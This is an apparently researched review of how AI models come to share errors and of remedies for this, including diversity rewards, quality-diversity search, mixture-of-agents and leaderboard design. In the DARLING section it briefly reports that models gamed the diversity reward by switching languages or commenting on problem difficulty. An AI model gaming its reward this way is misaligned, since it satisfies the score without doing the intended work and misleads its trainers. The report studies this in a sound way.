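To see where the gains came from, the researchers also trained each student on the correct labels. The student trained on the teacher's labels got 42% of the test questions right that the teacher could answer but this other version of the student could not, so it had evidently learned something from the teacher. A teacher too similar to the student would have less knowledge to add.

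Here, greater similarity is associated with a smaller improvement. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Testing whether similarity is the cause would require making two models more alike without changing how capable they are, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### Forecasts of world events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* examined 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which the study takes to mean that the three models work almost as a single forecaster.

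That figure is hard to interpret. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The shared outcome therefore raises the correlation, much as shared human ratings can when models score résumés. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The shared outcome alone will give their errors a correlation of 0.86. The study compares its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from other research. The human forecasters' errors on the same 568 questions would have been a better comparison.

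The averages give clearer evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. They were also much less accurate than the Metaculus community as a whole.

The study then tested whether the models' biases had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Between the start of that month and February 2023, the community's forecasts moved slightly towards what the models would later predict. But they also moved towards the actual outcomes, and once the study controlled for this, the models' apparent influence was no longer statistically significant.

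This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covered only the first few months after ChatGPT's release, and used forecasts from later models to measure influence. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, so they may be less inclined than most people to defer to a chatbot.

A final comparison suggests that the models may have learned some of their biases from people. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the community and the models overestimated the chance of a yes on largely the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87. On questions resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28, but the analysis covers only five topics, and chance could easily have produced the change. If the models did learn these biases from people, someone who consults several models may only find support for a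 mistake that people were already making.

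## Ways to keep models different, and what they cost

Consulting several models protects people only if the models don't all fail on the same input. Developers can try to prevent shared failures when they train models, search for new designs or combine models' answers. Leaderboard and conference organisers can also change what they reward. Most of these remedies require more data or computing power, or reduce accuracy, and there is little evidence on whether they stop different companies' models from failing together.

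### Several models from one dataset

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. They call it a conjunctive error when every model is wrong about the same person. Suppose a training method produces a model that wrongly rejects a certain loan applicant 10% of the time. If three such models fail independently, all three reject her 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if they always fail together.

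Training new models with different seeds can help a rejected applicant if the errors come from the seeds, but not if they come from the data. If a tenth of seeds lead to her rejection on any dataset, three models trained with different seeds give her three independent chances. But when a tenth of datasets produce errors about people like her with every seed, retraining on the same data doesn't help.

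The main theorem gives a condition under which fresh seeds do help. A training method is pointwise replicable if, for a fixed seed, it nearly always makes the same prediction about a person whichever dataset it draws from the population. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about her, and ρ the chance that two datasets lead to different predictions with the same seed. If q is below one half, then for a share of at least 1 − √ρ of datasets,

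P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, three models all fail together at most 0.8% of the time on at least 90% of datasets. Such a consistent method still produces varied models because, if the dataset hardly affects the prediction, most errors must come from the seed, and a fresh seed will usually avoid them.

The data needed for this consistency grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 in the example, and faster for known methods. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend the approach only to developers who need replicability anyway. Training k models on separate datasets takes only k times the data, and the chance that all of them fail falls to qᵏ.

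Training with new random seeds can't help a group that is missing from the data. If a group makes up one in a thousand applicants, a random sample needs about 4,600 people to have only a 1% chance of missing it, and each further tenfold reduction in that chance takes another 2,300. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this data requirement. Without examples, a model could accept the group's qualified members only by guessing, and an accurate model can't make many such guesses. A developer who knows which group is missing can recruit its members directly, which takes far less data.

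A developer with a fixed amount of data can split it between two models. In theory, both models will fail on the same input less often than a single model trained on all the data would fail in the worst case. But each model alone will usually be less accurate than the single model, so splitting helps people who can consult both but harms those who rely on one. The theory assumes that some available model fits the data perfectly.

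Building on the same pretrained model adds another source of joint failure. Suppose one pretrained model in ten has a blind spot that makes any product built on it reject the applicant half the time, while products built on the others never reject her. Three products built on separately chosen pretrained models all reject her about 0.0125% of the time. If they share one pretrained model, they all reject her 1.25% of the time, a hundred times as often.

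These are theorems about yes-or-no predictions, with no accompanying experiments. In practice, changing the random seed may do much less to keep models different. When one of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers failed, another that differed only in its seed also failed at least two thirds of the time.

### Rewarding a model for varied answers

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that changes the reward in reinforcement learning to keep the model from becoming repetitive. The model answers each prompt several times, and a trained classifier groups the answers that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. The reward is the diversity score multiplied by the answer's quality score.

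Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Those two have a diversity of 2/3, and the others have a diversity of 1. If the puns have a quality of 0.9, each gets a reward of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, so a distinct joke with a quality of 0.7 gets more. A distinct joke with a quality of 0.2 gets only 0.2, so novelty does not make up for a bad answer.

The table shows results for two Llama models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers.

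| Model and training | Winrate on AlpacaEval | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| 8 billion, ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| 8 billion, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters, starting model | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| 70 billion, ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| 70 billion, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

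The researchers asked the larger starting model four times where to look for a leather wallet, and all four answers were Amazon. After training with DARLING, the answers were Fossil, Coach and Bellroy (twice).

DARLING also improved accuracy in mathematics. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it raised two Qwen models' single-attempt success rates on competition problems by 1.9 and 3.5 percentage points, and the share of problems they solved at least once in 128 attempts by 10.2 and 7.6 points. Li and colleagues think that rewarding variety leads the model to explore more during training.

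DARLING's main drawback is that it needs a classifier, and a separate one for mathematics. A measure that needed less computation and counted unusual sequences of words did worse. On mathematics problems, the model often earned the diversity reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. On one set of hard prompts, the smaller Llama model won slightly less often after DARLING (31.1%) than after ordinary reinforcement learning (33.9%), but the difference is within the margin of error.

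DARLING makes a single model's answers more varied, which could also make different models agree less often. Two models that always recommend Amazon agree every time, but if each picked evenly at random from the same five shops, they would agree only a fifth of the time. Asking both models still wouldn't reveal any shop outside those five.

### Searching for many good solutions at once

Some search methods preserve variety because it helps them find better solutions. Novelty search ignores the score and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain that this can work better than optimising the score when the search has to pass through bad solutions to reach a good one. Novelty search works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large.

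Quality-diversity algorithms look for the best solution of each kind. To design fast robots with Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Choose a score, such as speed, and some features, such as height and weight.
2. Divide each feature into ranges. Ten ranges of height and ten of weight give a grid of 100 cells.
3. Generate some random designs, measure them and put each in its cell. If two designs land in the same cell, keep the faster one.
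4. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its robot and make a random change to the copy.
5. Measure the copy and find the cell it belongs in. Keep it if that cell is empty or if it is faster than the robot already there, which it then replaces.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the time or computing budget runs out.

In MAP-Elites, a tall robot competes only with robots of similar height and weight, so it can survive even if every short robot is faster. Keeping the five fastest robots overall might leave only short ones. A changed copy can also land in a different height and weight group from its parent, so progress on one kind of robot can help with another. In Mouret and Clune's preliminary experiments, MAP-Elites often found a better single solution than standard methods.

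Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that the algorithm needs a great many evaluations. That would be very expensive if each one meant training a large model. They also argue that the best solutions in different cells tend to share much of their underlying design. The grid preserves variety only in the features someone chose, so robots of every height and weight might all have the same weak joint.

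Recent systems use similar methods to search for computer programs. A language model rewrites existing programs, and an automatic test scores the results. According to *RankEvolve* (2026), which uses such a system to find better search algorithms, always rewriting the best program would quickly halt progress. Its system therefore divides the programs into "islands" that develop separately, each with its own MAP-Elites grid, which sorts programs by code length and by how much they differ from the rest. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also draws on islands and MAP-Elites, but that its developers give few details.

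The islands occasionally exchange programs so that good ideas can spread. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) copies strong programs to neighbouring islands but never an island's best one, so that the islands don't all end up with the same top program. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI agent in charge of each of three islands. Each agent occasionally sees its neighbours' best programs and decides whether to use them.

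It is hard to tell how much the islands contribute. Assumpção and colleagues credit their results to the interaction of several components. Peng and colleagues tested the value of letting agents run their own experiments, but left the islands unchanged. In their system, all the islands start from the same program and use the same language model, so they may share its tendencies. The system returns only the highest-scoring program. Variety helps it find a better program, but does not widen the range of programs in use unless someone keeps the others.

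### Combining answers from different models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had several models answer each prompt and then a model combine their answers into one. Their mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the gain came from using different models. In a two-stage version of the method, they compared combining answers from six models with combining six answers from the best of those models, which they call Self-MoA. The same model combined the answers in both cases. Self-MoA scored 65.7% and the mixture scored 59.1%.

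The six models' individual scores ranged from 25.4% to 53.1%, so mixing them lowered the average quality of the answers. In further tests on general knowledge, code and mathematics, both quality and diversity improved the result, but quality had the larger effect. Raising average quality by one standard deviation added 2.6 to 4.7 points, while the same increase in diversity added 1.4 to 2.8.

Mixing did win narrowly on a test that combined all three subjects without labelling each question's subject. The best mixture scored 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for repeated answers from the best all-round model. But using the right specialist for each subject scored 62.7%.

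Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the value of mixing depends on how the final answer is produced. Let M be the average quality of a team's answers and O the average quality of its best answer. Let s be the skill of whoever chooses between them, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for always picking the best. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

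Q = sO + (1 − s)M.

If the best single model has average quality μ, a mixed team beats it when s is above

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M).

Suppose μ is 70, M is 64 and O is 76, so s* is 0.5. A chooser with a skill of 0.75 gets an average quality of 73 from the mixed team, while one with a skill of 0.25 gets only 67.

The test covered 42 tasks, including debugging code and summarising incidents. The table shows how often the result beat a single answer from Claude Opus, so 50% means no improvement. In the rows where judges picked the answer, the original judges were scoring their own picks, which inflates their figures. The last column uses two judges who took no part in choosing.

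| Team | Final answer | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges picked one | 81% | 61% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Team members voted | 50% | 51% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Another model blended all three | 18% | 31% |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges picked one | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges picked one | 93% | 73% |

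Blending answers lets weak ones dilute strong ones, while picking one keeps only the best. This could explain why average quality mattered so much in Li and colleagues' tests, which all used blending. The answers from three copies of Opus barely differed, and the independent judges called every comparison a tie.

The experiment does not fully settle the disagreement, because Maryanskyy and colleagues never tried blending several answers from Opus, the approach that won in Li and colleagues' tests. Blending is not always so harmful, since both of Li and colleagues' blends beat every model that contributed to them on AlpacaEval. Claude Sonnet wrote the blended answers in the newer experiment, and it may simply have written worse answers than Opus.

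The team with Claude Haiku, a weaker model, did best and cost 60% less than the team with GPT-5.4. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot. But they had not planned this comparison, and dropping GPT-5.4 may have mattered as much as adding Haiku.

Mixing should therefore help most where good answers are easy to recognise, for example when a program can run the proposed code. An AI judge is less reliable, because it tends to favour models that make the same mistakes it does. If every answer is wrong, even a perfect judge can't pick a correct one, just as voting can't correct an error that all the versions of a program share.

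### Scoring models by what they add

A leaderboard could rank a model by its marginal contribution, the number of questions it gets right that no existing model does. Suppose the existing models together answer 90 of 100 questions. A new model that gets 88 of those 90 right and none of the other ten would contribute nothing, while one that gets 70 right in total, including four of the ten, would contribute four. An ordinary leaderboard would put the first model well ahead. Weighted winrate also gives developers a reason to work on tasks their rivals do badly.

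Scoring models by marginal contribution also has problems. Random guessing would get two or three of the ten right on a four-option test, so the score has to correct for luck. If two identical models are scored one after the other, the first gets all the credit. A contribution is also useful only if someone can tell that the new model's answer is right. Arena, HELM and Hugging Face's leaderboard rank each model by its own answers, so they provide no evidence on how developers would respond to a marginal-contribution score.

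Private and changing tests are already common. Kaggle decides its final rankings on a private test set, and Arena's visitors bring new prompts every day. Such tests make it harder to tune a model to particular questions, but new questions of the same kind still reward the same abilities. Even on ImageNot, a dataset designed to be unlike ImageNet, nine image classifiers ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. To encourage variety, tests would have to measure different things, and developers would have to aim at different tests. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key, and changing the questions makes scores from different years hard to compare.

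### Rewarding more than one kind of research

Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences use several scoring systems side by side and accept the best papers under each. Suppose a conference has room for two of these four papers:

| Paper | Novelty | Benchmark results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

Ranking by the average selects papers C and D. Giving one place to the most novel paper and the other to the one with the best benchmark results selects A and B. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already follows part of this idea, judging papers on correctness and significance without requiring benchmark gains.

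Another proposal is to choose by lottery among papers of nearly equal merit. If hurried reviewers all use benchmark scores as a shortcut, their errors are correlated, and adding more reviewers won't cancel them out. A lottery at least gives undervalued papers a chance. Some research funders have used lotteries to award grants.

Lotfi and colleagues also want funding and venues for exploratory work that existing metrics undervalue. They accept that nobody can reliably tell which neglected ideas are good, so they propose time-limited support and later checks on what it produced. The International Conference on Machine Learning already has a track for position papers, where researchers can criticise the field's evaluation methods. Lotfi and colleagues give no measurements of whether any of these schemes has made research methods more varied.

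Keeping AI systems different may also slow progress. Lotfi and colleagues cite models of scientific communities in which closely connected researchers agree sooner, but less connected ones are more likely to reach the right answer.

### The case for shared benchmarks

If every developer used its own tests, each could report the ones its model did best on, and customers would have no common basis for comparing models. Shared tests also let outsiders check developers' claims. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran 56 models on the same benchmarks, which let them show that practice on multiple-choice questions explained much of newer models' apparent progress.

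Measuring homogenisation depends on shared questions. Kim and colleagues could compare the errors of 349 models because all of them had answered the same ones. Without common tests, correlated errors would still exist but be much harder to detect.

Shared safety tests also prevent developers from avoiding difficult cases by writing easier tests of their own. A pass mark is less likely to reduce variety than a ranking, since every model that passes can stay in use however it works. But developers who all train for the same safety test may all miss the same dangers.

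Lotfi and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about what makes a model safe or aligned with human values. Developers may start optimising for a popular safety test before anyone has shown that it measures the right thing, and a test written into law is much harder to revise. Regulators could reduce both risks by combining a public test with private ones from several independent organisations, but this would require more evaluation work, and outsiders could only partly check the results.
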